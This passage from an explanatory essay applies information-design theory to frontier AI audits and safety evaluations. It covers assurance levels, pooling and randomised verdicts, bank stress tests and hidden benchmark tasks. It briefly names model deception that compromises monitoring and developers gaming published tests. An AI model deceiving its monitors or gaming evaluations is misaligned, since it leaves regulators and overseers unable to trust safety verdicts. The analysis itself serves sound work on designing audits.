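In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading AI audits. The levels measure how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how dangerous the model is, so they aren't a four-message report on danger. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, by contrast, do grade danger.

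| Level | Typical length | Main sources of evidence | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model from outside, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
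| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, but AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes these audits as the broadest in the existing literature, but notes that they don't check how well the company's staff understand their own systems.

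In the theory's terms, the assurance level describes the quality of the test, and the auditors' conclusion is the message. Suppose the regulator's prior belief that a model is safe is 0.6, and safe models always get a clean result. If a short audit catches half of the unsafe models, a clean result raises that belief to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If a longer audit catches 95 percent of them, a clean result raises it to 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97. A regulator with a threshold of 0.9 would approve the model only after the longer audit, even though both audits gave a clean result.

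The regulator therefore needs to know both the level and the conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state them separately. A combined grade would hide the difference between a model that did badly in a thorough audit and one that did well in a superficial one.

If the parties fix the level before the audit starts, the regulator can learn nothing from the level alone about whether the model is safe. That changes if the company can end the audit early. If a company planned an AAL-2 audit but settled for AAL-1 after seeing the first results, the regulator would have reason to be suspicious, whatever the auditors concluded.

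## Which scores to reveal and which to pool

After choosing how many grades to use, an evaluator must decide which scores go into each. Suppose the best test gives every model a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest, and the evaluator's payoff depends only on m, the average score that a message implies. The evaluator can report a score exactly or pool it with others, and the best choice depends on the shape of the payoff curve.

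### Which averages a report can produce

Whatever the report, its averages must be a mean-preserving contraction of the scores, with the same mean and no more spread.

To check whether a planned distribution of averages meets this condition, pick a level x and measure how far each model falls short of it, counting zero for models above x. Pooling can only reduce the mean shortfall, because models above x then make up for some of those below. Write F₀(s) for the share of models that score s or less, and F(s) for the share whose message implies an average of s or less. The mean shortfalls after and before pooling are the two sides of

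∫₀ˣ F(s) ds ≤ ∫₀ˣ F₀(s) ds

This must hold for every x, with equality at x = 1 so that the overall mean stays the same. Curello and Sinander (2022) point out in *The comparative statics of persuasion* that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that every distribution that meets it can be produced by some report.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean shortfall below 0.5 is 0.125. The evaluator can produce averages of 0.25 and 0.75, equally often, by announcing whether the score is above 0.5. Half of the models are then in a group whose average is 0.25 below 0.5, so the mean shortfall is still 0.125, the most that any report can produce. The evaluator can't produce averages of 0.1 and 0.9 equally often, because the mean shortfall would be 0.2. Any beliefs that averaged to the prior were feasible with two states, but with a continuous score, too few models lie near the ends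 of the scale to produce such extreme averages.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represent each report as a convex curve by plotting the mean shortfall against x. Full disclosure gives the highest curve and silence the lowest, and every convex curve between them corresponds to some report.

### Exact about bad models, vague about good ones

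A convex payoff curve still makes full disclosure best, and a concave one makes silence best. An evaluator that has to guess the regulator's threshold has an S-shaped curve, which is convex at low scores, favouring separating them, and concave at high scores, favouring pooling them. Its best report is upper censorship, in which it reports scores below some cutoff a exactly and gives all higher scores a single message, from which the regulator infers an average score of b.

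To find the cutoff, consider a model that scores exactly a. Moving it into the pool raises the payoff from that model by v(b) − v(a). It also lowers the pool's average a little, which costs (b − a) · v′(b) across the other models in the pool. At the best cutoff the two are equal:

v(b) − v(a) = (b − a) · v′(b)

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the curve is v(m) = 3m² − 2m³. The average score above a is b = (1 + a)/2, and the equation gives a = 0.25 and b = 0.625. (Curello and Sinander solve the same case in a proof, with payoffs a third as large, which doesn't change a or b.) The evaluator therefore reports exact scores for the worst quarter of models and says only "above 0.25" about the rest.

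The table compares this report with three others. The last column assumes that the curve comes from a privately known threshold, and that each approval gives the regulator the model's score minus that threshold.

| Report | Evaluator's payoff | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| Pass/fail with the best single cutoff, 0.21 | 0.524 | 0.122 |
| Upper censorship from 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.127 |
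| Full disclosure | 0.500 | 0.150 |

Pass/fail is suboptimal here, but it gives the evaluator about nine tenths of the most it can gain over reporting nothing. An evaluator with this payoff would have little reason to object to a law requiring a simple pass or fail. The regulator would have slightly more reason to object, because pass/fail is less informative than upper censorship. It pools all models below 0.21, and its upper group contains the whole upper-censorship pool plus a few more models.

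When the evaluator knows the regulator's threshold, a pass/fail report serves the evaluator as well as a more detailed one. In the earlier example, the regulator approved at an average of 80 out of 100, and the evaluator passed every model above 60. Reporting the lower scores exactly would not have helped the evaluator, since the regulator would have refused those models anyway. When the threshold is unknown, a model that scores 0.2 has about a 10 percent chance of approval if its exact score is reported, and one that scores 0.05 has less than 1 percent, so the evaluator benefits from distinguishing between them.

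*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) proves that upper censorship also remains optimal when the regulator chooses the better action more often than the worse one, but not always, provided the evaluator cares only about which action the regulator chooses. If individual scores have positive probability, the evaluator may need to randomise the report for a score at the cutoff.

Pooling hurts the developers of the safest models. It lowers the probability of approval from 0.99 to 0.68 for a model that scores 0.95, and raises it from 0.22 to 0.68 for a model that scores 0.3. The developer of the higher-scoring model would want to publish its own result, and if the regulator believed it, the pool would start to break up.

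The pool also removes any reward for improving a model from 0.3 to 0.9. The theory leaves out this effect because it takes the scores as given. Curello and Sinander discuss an economic model by Andriy Zapechelnyuk that includes it. In that model, a regulator that wants to help consumers sets a rating system, and producers then choose the quality and price of their products. Under some conditions on costs and demand, the regulator's problem is mathematically the same as a persuasion problem, and Curello and Sinander show that ratings should become more informative when quality becomes costlier to produce.

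### What makes the evaluator reveal more

Convexity favours disclosure, so a more convex payoff curve should make the report more informative. Curello and Sinander prove this for S-shaped curves, whatever the distribution of scores. Under their loose definition, a new curve is more convex than the old one if, wherever the straight line between two points on the old curve lies on or above that curve, the same is true of the new curve.

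Giving the evaluator a fixed share of the regulator's payoff has this effect. In the illustration, an evaluator that valued the regulator's gain as highly as its own payoff would report exact scores up to 0.42 instead of 0.25. Kamenica and Gentzkow's warning that closer interests can make a report less informative still applies to other kinds of alignment, for instance if the evaluator cares a lot about the regulator's payoff when that payoff is low and hardly at all when it is high.

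Improving the test is a less reliable way to inform the regulator. A more informative test spreads the scores out, but Curello and Sinander prove that for any change in the distribution of continuous scores, there is some payoff curve for which the evaluator's best report does not become more informative. Deeper access therefore lets evaluators tell a regulator more, but whether they do depends on their payoffs.

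*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) adds a legal minimum of disclosure to the S-shaped case and finds that a stricter minimum changes what the evaluator reveals above the cutoff and also moves the cutoff itself. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the law requires every report to state whether the score is above 0.6. The evaluator then pools scores above 0.6 into one group and scores from 0.45 to 0.6 into another, and reports scores below 0.45 exactly.

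The law did not cover scores between 0.25 and 0.45. But models in that range can no longer share a message with models above 0.6, so the best pool they can join has an average of 0.525 instead of 0.625, and pooling is worth less. The regulator's gain rises from 0.127 to 0.147, close to the 0.150 it would get from full disclosure. The evaluator's payoff falls to 0.510.

### Putting the worst models with the best

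A payoff curve can also be concave at low scores, convex in the middle and concave at high scores. If most scores lie near the middle, the evaluator does best by pooling the lowest scores into one group and the highest into another, and reporting the middle ones exactly. If scores are more spread out, a more unusual report may work better.

Suppose 100 models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The regulator blocks a model if the evaluator's message implies an average score below 30, restricts it to vetted users if the average is at least 30 but below 70, and allows full release at 70 or above. The evaluator earns 0.5 for each restricted release and 1 for each full release. These two steps correspond to the curve's two humps. If the evaluator reveals nothing, the average is 50, so every model gets a restricted release and the evaluator earns a total of 50.

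It could earn 75 by splitting the models into two equal groups, one averaging 70 and the other 30. No report can do better, because 75 is the height of the string over the payoff curve. One such split gives the better grade to models that score above 55 or below 5. The 45 models above 55 average 77.5 and the five below 5 average 2.5, so together they average 70. The models between 5 and 55 average 30 and get the lower grade.

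The evaluator can get the same result by giving the better grade to all models above 60 and to one in six of the rest, chosen at random. A fixed cutoff can't match this. When scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, any cutoff creates two groups whose averages are 50 points apart, but the regulator's thresholds are only 40 points apart. With a cutoff at 60, the lower group averages 30, which just meets the threshold for restricted release, but the upper group averages 80, which is 10 points above the threshold for full release. The evaluator gets 40 full releases and 60 restricted ones, for a payoff of 70. No report gives a higher payoff if it never grades a lower-scoring model above a higher-scoring one.

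Economists call the report that earns 75 "bi-pooling" because it divides an interval of scores between two messages whose ranges overlap. The main works on it are *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2021) and *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023). In the mean-only case with a continuous score, the evaluator can always do best by cutting the scale into intervals and, within each one, reporting scores exactly, giving them all one message, or dividing them between two messages. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) derives the same result from a more general one that also covers several dimensions.

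The proof starts from the fact that a report's payoff is an average over its messages. If a report is a mixture of two others, its payoff is the same mixture of their payoffs, so one of the two must do at least as well. The evaluator can therefore ignore mixtures. Within an interval, two averages are enough, for the same reason that a third message was useless with two states.

An evaluator that knows the form of the best report must still work out where the intervals go. With two states, it only had to draw the lowest concave curve above its payoffs. Here it needs a convex curve of prices, and Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack explain in their 2026 survey of the same title that there is usually no single lowest one. One curve may be lower at some scores and a second curve lower at others, and the better choice depends on how common those scores are. Economists therefore guess a report and use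 prices to check the guess.

Frontier models get scores for several dangers at once, which gives evaluators more ways to pool results. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* gives an example with two scores in which the unique best outcome comes from revealing only their sum. An evaluator in that position would publish one total for, say, hacking and biological risk, so a model with one serious weakness would look the same as a model with two moderate ones. Curello and Sinander's rule that more convex payoffs lead to more informative reports fails with several scores, except when the original curve is convex or concave throughout.

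### What it costs to keep models in order

A regulator might refuse to accept a grade that ranks a model scoring 3 above one scoring 50. Kolotilin and colleagues work out the sender's best report when higher scores can never get worse messages and messages can't be randomised. For smooth curves that bend down, then up, then down, this report pools the bottom scores, reveals the middle ones and pools the top ones. The revealed band may shrink to a single cutoff, or it may be best to report nothing.

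Whether the restriction lowers the evaluator's payoff depends on the straight line that touches the two humps from above. One cutoff puts the lower group's average at the left point of contact. If the upper group's average then lies beyond the right point of contact, as it did with 80 and 70 in the example, bi-pooling beats every ordered report. The best ordered report is then either a single cutoff or silence, so a plain pass/fail report can be the best that the evaluator is allowed to give.

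The usual methods don't work for ordered reports, because a mixture of two ordered reports isn't always ordered. Kolotilin and colleagues instead construct a better ordered report for each one that has the wrong form.

They also give reasons for keeping grades in the same order as scores. A school that gave better grades to worse students would seem unfair, and students could exploit the system. AI developers could exploit a similar scheme. In the example, the developer of a model that scores 20 would get a full release if it could bring the score below 5, perhaps by submitting a version with weaker safeguards. If every developer with a score between 5 and 55 did this, all the models would get the better grade. Their average true score would be at most 50, and a regulator that understood what had happened would release none of them fully.

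### Regulators who look beyond the average

Suppose the regulator worries about disasters, and a model's expected harm is the cube of the gap between its score and a perfect score of 1. A score of 0.8 then means an expected harm of 0.008, while an even chance of scoring 0.6 or 1 means 0.032, four times as much.

The problem still fits the mean-only case. Curello and Sinander note that if payoffs depend on the average of some function of the score, the analyst can use that function as the score. For example, a regulator that compares expected harm with a limit needs only the average harm that a message implies. The evaluator can therefore replace each score with its expected harm and solve the same problem as before, although this may change the shape of the payoff curve and the spread of the scores.

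This approach doesn't work for other regulators. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2023) studies a receiver that chooses a level of action, such as how widely to release a model. Whatever the receiver believes, it has one best level, and its expected payoff falls as it moves away from that level in either direction. The paper proves that the sender never needs a message that pools more than two states.

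With three possible scores, the evaluator can split any message into messages that each cover at most two scores, without changing what the regulator does. Suppose a message covers equal numbers of models that score 40, 60 and 80, and the regulator responds to the average. The evaluator can replace it with two messages, "60" and "40 or 80". Both imply an average of 60, so the regulator responds as before. In general, the beliefs that lead to a given response form a straight line across the triangle of possible beliefs. The line ends on the triangle's edges, where at most two scores are possible, and the evaluator can replace the original message with messages at those ends.

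By the same method, the evaluator could replace "above 0.25" in the upper-censorship example with many messages such as "0.3 or 0.95" and "0.5 or 0.75", each with an average of 0.625. The regulator would learn much more about each model and make the same decisions. This doesn't conflict with the limits on the number of messages, because a report made of pairs may need many messages.

The result fails if the receiver has no single best level to move towards. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky imagine a ruler with three castles, one of them undefended, and an enemy who can attack two. If the ruler says nothing, the enemy finds the undefended castle two times in three. Any message that rules out one castle lets the enemy find it every time.

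In the mean-only case, splitting messages into pairs makes no difference to the evaluator. For most other payoffs, it lets the evaluator do better. A message that covers three scores can be split into two messages that lead to the same level, one covering the first and second scores and the other the first and third. Moving a few models with the first score from one message to the other raises the regulator's level after one message and lowers it after the other. Unless the two effects on the evaluator cancel exactly, moving models in one of the two directions makes the evaluator better off.

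Silence pools everything, so with three or more states it is almost never the best report. It can be best only if the evaluator's marginal payoffs in the different states satisfy an exact equation. With two states this equation always has a solution, which is why silence could be best for a whole range of curves and priors in the earlier examples. With three, a small change in the payoffs usually removes the solution. This is true even if the evaluator and regulator disagree in every state, so that a higher level would benefit one and hurt the other. Two exceptions are the mean-only case and an evaluator whose payoff is exactly the negative of the regulator's.

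The theorem does not show how much the evaluator gains by reporting, and the gain may be very small. It holds only if the regulator can adjust its decision in small steps. If the regulator can only approve or refuse, and would approve without a report, an evaluator that wants approval should report nothing, however many scores there are.

### A standard of confidence

Safety standards often ask for confidence that a risk is below some limit. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky include a case that fits, in which the receiver takes on a project only if it has a probability of at least κ of succeeding. The project succeeds if the receiver's ability exceeds the project's difficulty. In the AI version, a model can safely handle any level of release up to its score, and the regulator allows the highest level y for which it is at least κ sure that the score is y or more.

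With a single limit, this is the pass/fail benchmark, where a model is "safe" if its risk is below the limit and the approval threshold is κ. With many levels, the evaluator's best report is quite different from upper censorship.

Suppose κ is 0.9, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the evaluator prefers higher levels. If the evaluator reports nothing, the regulator can be 90 percent sure only that a model scores at least 10, so every model gets a level of 10. If the evaluator reports every score, the average level is 50. The best report gives each model that scores above 10 its true score, and randomly assigns those same scores to the models below 10, so that each reported score covers one low-scoring model for every nine that earned it. A report of "70" is then correct nine times in ten, so the regulator allows a level of 70. The average level under this report is 55.

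No report can do better. For any level z, at least 90 percent of the models that are allowed z or more must score z or more. The number allowed z or more is therefore at most the number that score z or more, divided by 0.9. The evaluator's report reaches this maximum for every z at once. The curvature of the payoff, which determined the best report in the mean-only case, therefore has no effect here as long as the evaluator prefers higher levels.

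This evaluator is practically transparent about nine models in ten. All of its gain comes from the worst tenth, which would have been allowed a level of 5 on average and now gets 55. The evaluator also doesn't care which bad model is pooled with which good one. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky note that many reports are tied for best in this case, including one that pairs the worst state with the best, the next worst with the next best, and so on, which would clear a model that scores 0 for a level of 100.

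A confidence standard allows this because it depends only on how many models fail, not on how badly. If the regulator used the average score instead, a 0 hidden among the 100s would lower the average more than a 9 would, so the evaluator would hide the worst models last.

### Stress tests for banks

The best-known case for pooling extremes comes from banking, where regulators run stress tests to find out which banks could survive a crisis. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, when the US Congress made the tests compulsory, it required the Federal Reserve to disclose the results but let regulators decide how much detail to publish. It also cites two professors, Haresh Sapra of Chicago Booth and Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania, who advised caution about publishing details of individual banks.

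Goldstein had worked out the reason with Yaron Leitner of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Banks that don't know which of them will run short of money can share the risk. Once a test has shown which bank is weak, nobody will share risk with it on the same terms. Economists call this loss of risk sharing the Hirshleifer effect. But if investors fear that most banks are weak, they may refuse to deal with any of them, and the regulator then has to disclose some information to get the market going. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldstein and Leitner found that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and some information in bad times.

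The published version, Goldstein and Leitner (2018), *Stress tests and information disclosure*, gives conditions under which the best policy is full disclosure, no disclosure or a single cutoff. In other cases the best policy has several cutoffs or does not group the banks in order of strength. As Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky describe it, the regulator pools the weakest banks it wants funded with the strongest, then the slightly less weak with the slightly less strong. The weakest and strongest of these banks get the most funding.

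An example with invented numbers shows how this can help. Four banks each need to raise 100 by selling an asset. The assets are worth 160, 110, 90 and 80, and investors pay the average value of the assets with the same grade. The strongest bank knows its asset is worth 160 and can raise money in other ways, so it won't sell for less than 120.

- Under full disclosure, only the two strongest banks raise enough.

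- Under silence, investors would offer 110. The strongest bank withdraws, the other three assets average 93, and none of their owners raises enough.

- The best ordered grades rescue three banks, for instance by giving the top three one grade and a price of 120.

- If the regulator pairs the strongest with the weakest, both sell for 120. The middle two average 100 and sell for that. All four banks are rescued.

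The weakest bank gets 120 and the second strongest gets 100. Investors accept this because, on average, they break even on each grade.

There are practical reasons to expect an AI regulator to object to a grade that pools the most dangerous models with the safest, even though a regulator that maximised its expected payoff would accept one if the average was good enough. An investor who buys both assets recovers the loss on one from the gain on the other, but the safe model does nothing to compensate people harmed by the unsafe model that shared its grade. Only a handful of developers release frontier models, so a regulator can't count on bad luck averaging out. It would also have to explain to the developer of the second-safest model why a much more dangerous one had been released more widely. Even for banks, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky doubt that anyone could design a test that pools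 only the weakest and the strongest.

The banking argument also depends on the regulator valuing the survival of weak banks, which pooling makes possible by bringing them investors' money. A release decision has no such benefit, because approving an unsafe model does not make it safer.

The roles also differ, because in Goldstein and Leitner's model the regulator already has all the results and chooses what investors may see. The closest parallel in AI is a regulator that receives every score and publishes only broad grades, perhaps to avoid telling attackers which models have the weakest safeguards. An evaluator that wanted to withhold scores from the regulator would need a different argument.

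## Randomised reports

Several of the best reports so far depend on chance. The benchmark evaluator passes one unsafe model in six, and the test results don't determine which, so it has to draw lots or do something equivalent. Evaluations can also involve chance in other ways, such as picking tasks at random, and an argument for one use of chance may not apply to another.

### Four uses of chance

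The theory is mostly about chance in the message. A report is randomised if two models with the same results can get different messages, so π(m | ω) is strictly between 0 and 1 for some message m and state ω. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, call a rule that never does this "partitional", because it divides the states into groups and gives each group a single message.

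An evaluator could also choose its reporting rule at random. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this gains it nothing, because some single rule always leads to the same outcomes as the random choice. If the regulator sees which rule came up, the evaluator's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the possible rules, so it can't exceed the best of them.

Suppose the benchmark evaluator rolls a die before the tests. On a six it passes every model, and on any other number it reports the truth. If the regulator sees the die, it learns nothing from a pass after a six, so it refuses release. After any other number it approves the 60 percent of models that are safe. The approval rate is 5/6 × 0.6, or 50 percent, which is worse for the evaluator than the 60 percent it gets from full disclosure. If the regulator doesn't see the die, safe models always pass and unsafe ones pass with probability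 1/6. This is the benchmark's best rule, and it raises the approval rate to two thirds, so the die helps the evaluator only if the regulator can't see it.

Evaluators may also choose test tasks at random or keep them secret, and they may add random noise to published statistics to protect the privacy of people in the data. If the model is already finished, both practices only make the results less precise, and the theory treats them like any other imprecise test. But a developer that can still change its model will prepare for the test it expects, so randomness can affect how safe the model is as well as what the regulator learns.

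### Why drawing lots helps the evaluator

A fixed rule always gives the same message for the same state, so it can produce only a few beliefs. With two states, it either separates them or doesn't, which leaves the benchmark regulator with a belief of 0, 0.6 or 1. The evaluator wants a belief of 0.9, which requires passing exactly six of the 36 unsafe models among its 90. A fixed rule must pass all 36 or none, but the evaluator can pass six by drawing lots. Kamenica and Lin point out that if the law forbade the prosecutor to randomise, he would choose a fully revealing investigation, and convictions would fall from 60 percent to 30 percent.

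With more than two possible scores, the evaluator may need to randomise its report for only one of them. Kolotilin and colleagues study discrete scores and a payoff that is S-shaped in the average score. The best report is then upper censorship, and the evaluator randomises only for models that score exactly at the cutoff.

Suppose v(m) = 3m² − 2m³, and 90 models score 0, 90 score 0.2 and 90 score 0.9. The evaluator reports the zeros exactly and pools the models that score 0.9. It can also add models that score 0.2 to the pool. The earlier condition for the best cutoff, v(b) − v(a) = (b − a) · v′(b), still applies, and with a = 0.2 it gives b = 0.65. The evaluator should therefore add models that score 0.2 until the pool's average falls to 0.65. This takes 50 of the 90, since (90 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.2)/140 = 0.65. The evaluator picks the 50 at random and reports the other 40 exactly.

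The theorem also covers an evaluator that may not randomise or give a better message to a lower score. Its best report has the same cutoff score, and it pools either all the models at that score or none of them. In the example it pools them all:

| Report | Evaluator's payoff | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Upper censorship with lots at 0.2 | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| Pooling all models that score 0.2 or 0.9 | 0.383 | 0.080 |
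| Full disclosure | 0.359 | 0.136 |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier table on upper censorship. Randomising reports raises the evaluator's payoff by only about 1 percent, but banning it would reduce the regulator's gain by a sixth. In the benchmark, however, a ban would greatly benefit the regulator, because the evaluator would disclose everything. A regulator that wants to ban randomised reports therefore needs to know what the evaluator would do instead.

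### Doing without lots

With continuous scores, no probability is concentrated at the cutoff, so the evaluator can move the cutoff slightly instead of randomising. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) prove that there is always an optimal report that doesn't use randomisation if no exact score has positive probability, the receiver chooses from a finite number of decisions, and the sender cares only about the decision.

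Such a report may have to rank some models out of order, as in bi-pooling. Kolotilin and colleagues give an example with three discrete scores, two of them almost equal, and the same thing can happen in a version of the benchmark. Suppose the 54 safe models score 1, and the best test can distinguish six very bad models, which score 0, from 30 slightly better ones, which score 0.01. The regulator approves a group of models if their average score is at least 0.9. The evaluator can pass the safe models and the six that score 0, which average exactly 0.9, and so get 60 approvals. It doesn't need to draw lots, but it fails 30 models that are marginally safer than six of those it passes.

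A full record of an AI model's tests includes every answer it gave, so two models would almost never have identical records. An evaluator could use a trivial difference between the records instead of a lottery. Kamenica and Lin describe a school that grades students on several attributes, only some of which matter to the employer or the school. They call a grading policy fair if students with the same relevant attributes get the same grade. They show that, with finitely many states and decisions and setting aside coincidental preferences, any school that gains from committing to a grading policy prefers an unfair one. A ban on lotteries would therefore do little if the evaluator could still sort unsafe models by, for example, the length of their answers.

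### How a short test can replace a lottery

Suppose a safe model always passes a safety task, while an unsafe one fails each task with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An evaluator sets five tasks and passes only the models that get through all of them. It passes every safe model and 0.7⁵ = 16.8 percent of the unsafe ones. The benchmark's best rule passes one in six unsafe models, or 16.7 percent. A short test with no lottery can thus produce almost the same pass rates as a perfect test followed by a lottery.

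The small difference matters in the benchmark because a model that passed the five tasks would be safe with probability 0.899, and the regulator requires 0.9. If the tasks were slightly harder, so that unsafe models failed each one with probability 0.302, the regulator would approve every model that passed.

With ten of the original tasks, only 2.8 percent of unsafe models would pass. A model that passed would then be safe with probability 0.98, and the share of models approved would fall from about 67 percent to 61 percent. The regulator would prefer this longer test, but an evaluator that wants approvals would prefer the five-task test. The regulator can't tell from the error rate whether the evaluator stopped at five tasks to save money or to protect its approvals.

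The regulator could ask what more tasks would cost, or have someone else set five new ones for a model that has passed. A safe model would pass again, while an unsafe one would fail with probability 0.83. This check assumes the results are independent. If one unsafe model in six can pass every task of this type, more of them will never catch it.

### Objections to randomised verdicts

A developer whose model fails while an identical one passes will consider the verdict unfair. The evaluator can reply that both models had the same chance before the draw, and that every short test also treats some identical models differently. But unequal treatment is easier to excuse in a short test, because the evaluator doesn't know which models are unsafe. In the benchmark, an evaluator that runs the full test and then draws lots gives all its extra approvals to models it knows are unsafe, and the regulator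 doesn't benefit. The reply is more convincing in the example with three scores, where a lottery leaves the regulator better informed than the best ordered report without one.

Courts might also regard a randomised verdict as arbitrary. The closest precedent concerns secrecy in American bank stress tests. In December 2024, banks and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, claiming that the opacity of its tests violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, the Federal Reserve promised that year to disclose its models after the groups sued, and its board later approved a proposal to do so by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) then asked for public comment on its models and the hypothetical recessions it uses. Hintze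 (2026) reported in February that the Board had settled the year's scenarios but was still taking comments on the disclosure framework. An April 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee still cited the framework as a proposed rule.

A regulator could publish the lottery's odds and apply them to everyone. Tax authorities already choose some returns for audit at random, but chance determines only which returns they examine, and the bill depends on what they find. In a randomised report, chance changes the verdict after the evaluator has the evidence, so a random choice of verdicts should be much harder to defend in court than a random choice of tests.

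Outsiders may also be unable to check that the evaluator drew lots honestly. An evaluator that should pass one unsafe model in six might pass more and blame luck. Even an evaluator that follows the rule will pass at least four out of ten unsafe models about 7 percent of the time. With only a few frontier models a year, a regulator might wait a long time for convincing evidence of cheating, even if it eventually learned which models had been unsafe.

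Kamenica and Lin's main theorem makes this problem more serious. With finitely many states and decisions, and apart from coincidental cases, a sender gains from randomising if and only if it gains from being able to commit. If a fixed rule is best, each state already leads to the decision the sender likes best among those its messages can produce, because otherwise it could do better by occasionally sending a different message in that state. It would therefore send the same messages without any promise. An evaluator that needs a lottery does depend on its promise, because it has promised to fail five unsafe models in six and would rather pass them all. The two gains need not be similar in size, and Kamenica and Lin construct cases in which one is large and the other tiny.

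The number drawn has to stay hidden until the regulator has decided, and somebody has to be able to check it later. Suppose the evaluator registered a rule before the tests that an unsafe model will pass if a die shows a six, and an official rolled the die in public afterwards. The regulator would know the number, and the approval rate would fall to 50 percent, as in the earlier example with a visible die. Publishing the number after each decision would reveal which approved models were unsafe, and a regulator that could still withdraw its approval would do so. An independent auditor could instead check the draw and confirm only that the evaluator had obeyed it.

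Titova and Zhang suggest a different remedy, in which a machine does the randomising. They study voluntary disclosure by a sender who can be vague but can't lie. When the receiver breaks ties in a fixed way, this sender can do as well as one with full commitment only if some best report is not randomised and gives the sender at least as high a payoff in every state as revealing that state would. If chance determines which statements the sender can prove, the best report may also be randomised.

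In the benchmark, the machine would issue a certificate to every safe model and to one in six unsafe models. The evaluator could withhold a certificate but would always want to show it. Because the evaluator couldn't forge certificates for the other unsafe models, the regulator would need to trust only the machine.

### Hiding the tasks from developers

These calculations all assume that the model's safety is fixed. If a developer can still change its model, publishing the test gives the developer a reason to work on the listed tasks and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies whether evaluators can prevent this by choosing tasks at random.

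In their model, society cares about a large set of tasks, and the evaluator and the developer each know only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will draw tasks and score the results. The developer then chooses the model with the highest expected score, and the evaluator draws the tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published list that leaves out some tasks, the developer's best model is not the best for society in some circumstances. No reward attached to the list can make the developer work on a task that will never affect its score.

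Suppose the evaluator instead draws a single task from a private collection. The developer doesn't know what is in the collection, so it prepares for whatever it thinks might be there, possibly including tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is at most

4B × TV(μ, π̃)

In this formula μ is the importance of each task to society (elsewhere it is a belief about safety), π̃ is the developer's belief about which task will come up, and TV is the total variation distance between μ and π̃. B is the largest possible difference in score between any two models on any one task. If the developer's belief matches the tasks' importance, the loss is zero. But the loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds nothing once the distance reaches a quarter.

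A score from one task is very noisy. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but it also shows the developer more of the collection. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters to society, the bound on the loss after t rounds grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and four drawn per round, this fraction is 9 percent after ten rounds and 50 percent after a hundred.

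The evaluator can offset this by looking for gaps in its collection and filling them. If ρ is the rate at which it corrects the collection and σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, Truong and colleagues' rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round is

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With N = 400, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives 3.4, so the evaluator would use three or four tasks at a time. An evaluator that corrects its collection faster can reveal more of it.

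Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation built from MMLU-Pro, a large set of academic questions. They took 400 tasks that drew on eight underlying skills, and the simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. Over 200 rounds, the developer's model drifted steadily further from what society wanted if there were no corrections, but with corrections the drift peaked and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate.

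The simulated developers behaved as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how real developers would respond. A developer that correctly guessed how little the evaluator knew would have no reason to prepare for anything else. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

### An uncertain pass mark

A regulator may also want developers to volunteer private results from their own tests. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) finds that an uncertain pass mark can help.

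Their receiver announces a test with a limited number of possible results. The sender may have conclusive evidence of the state, which it can disclose or pretend not to have. The receiver then chooses an action, which we can think of as how widely to release a model. She wants the action to match the state as closely as possible, but the sender always wants a higher action.

If the receiver chose the test after the sender decided what to disclose, she would want only to learn as much as possible, and a fixed pass mark would be best. When she announces the test in advance, it also affects what the sender discloses. The best pass/fail test then fails all low states, passes all high ones, and passes those in between with a probability that rises linearly with the state.

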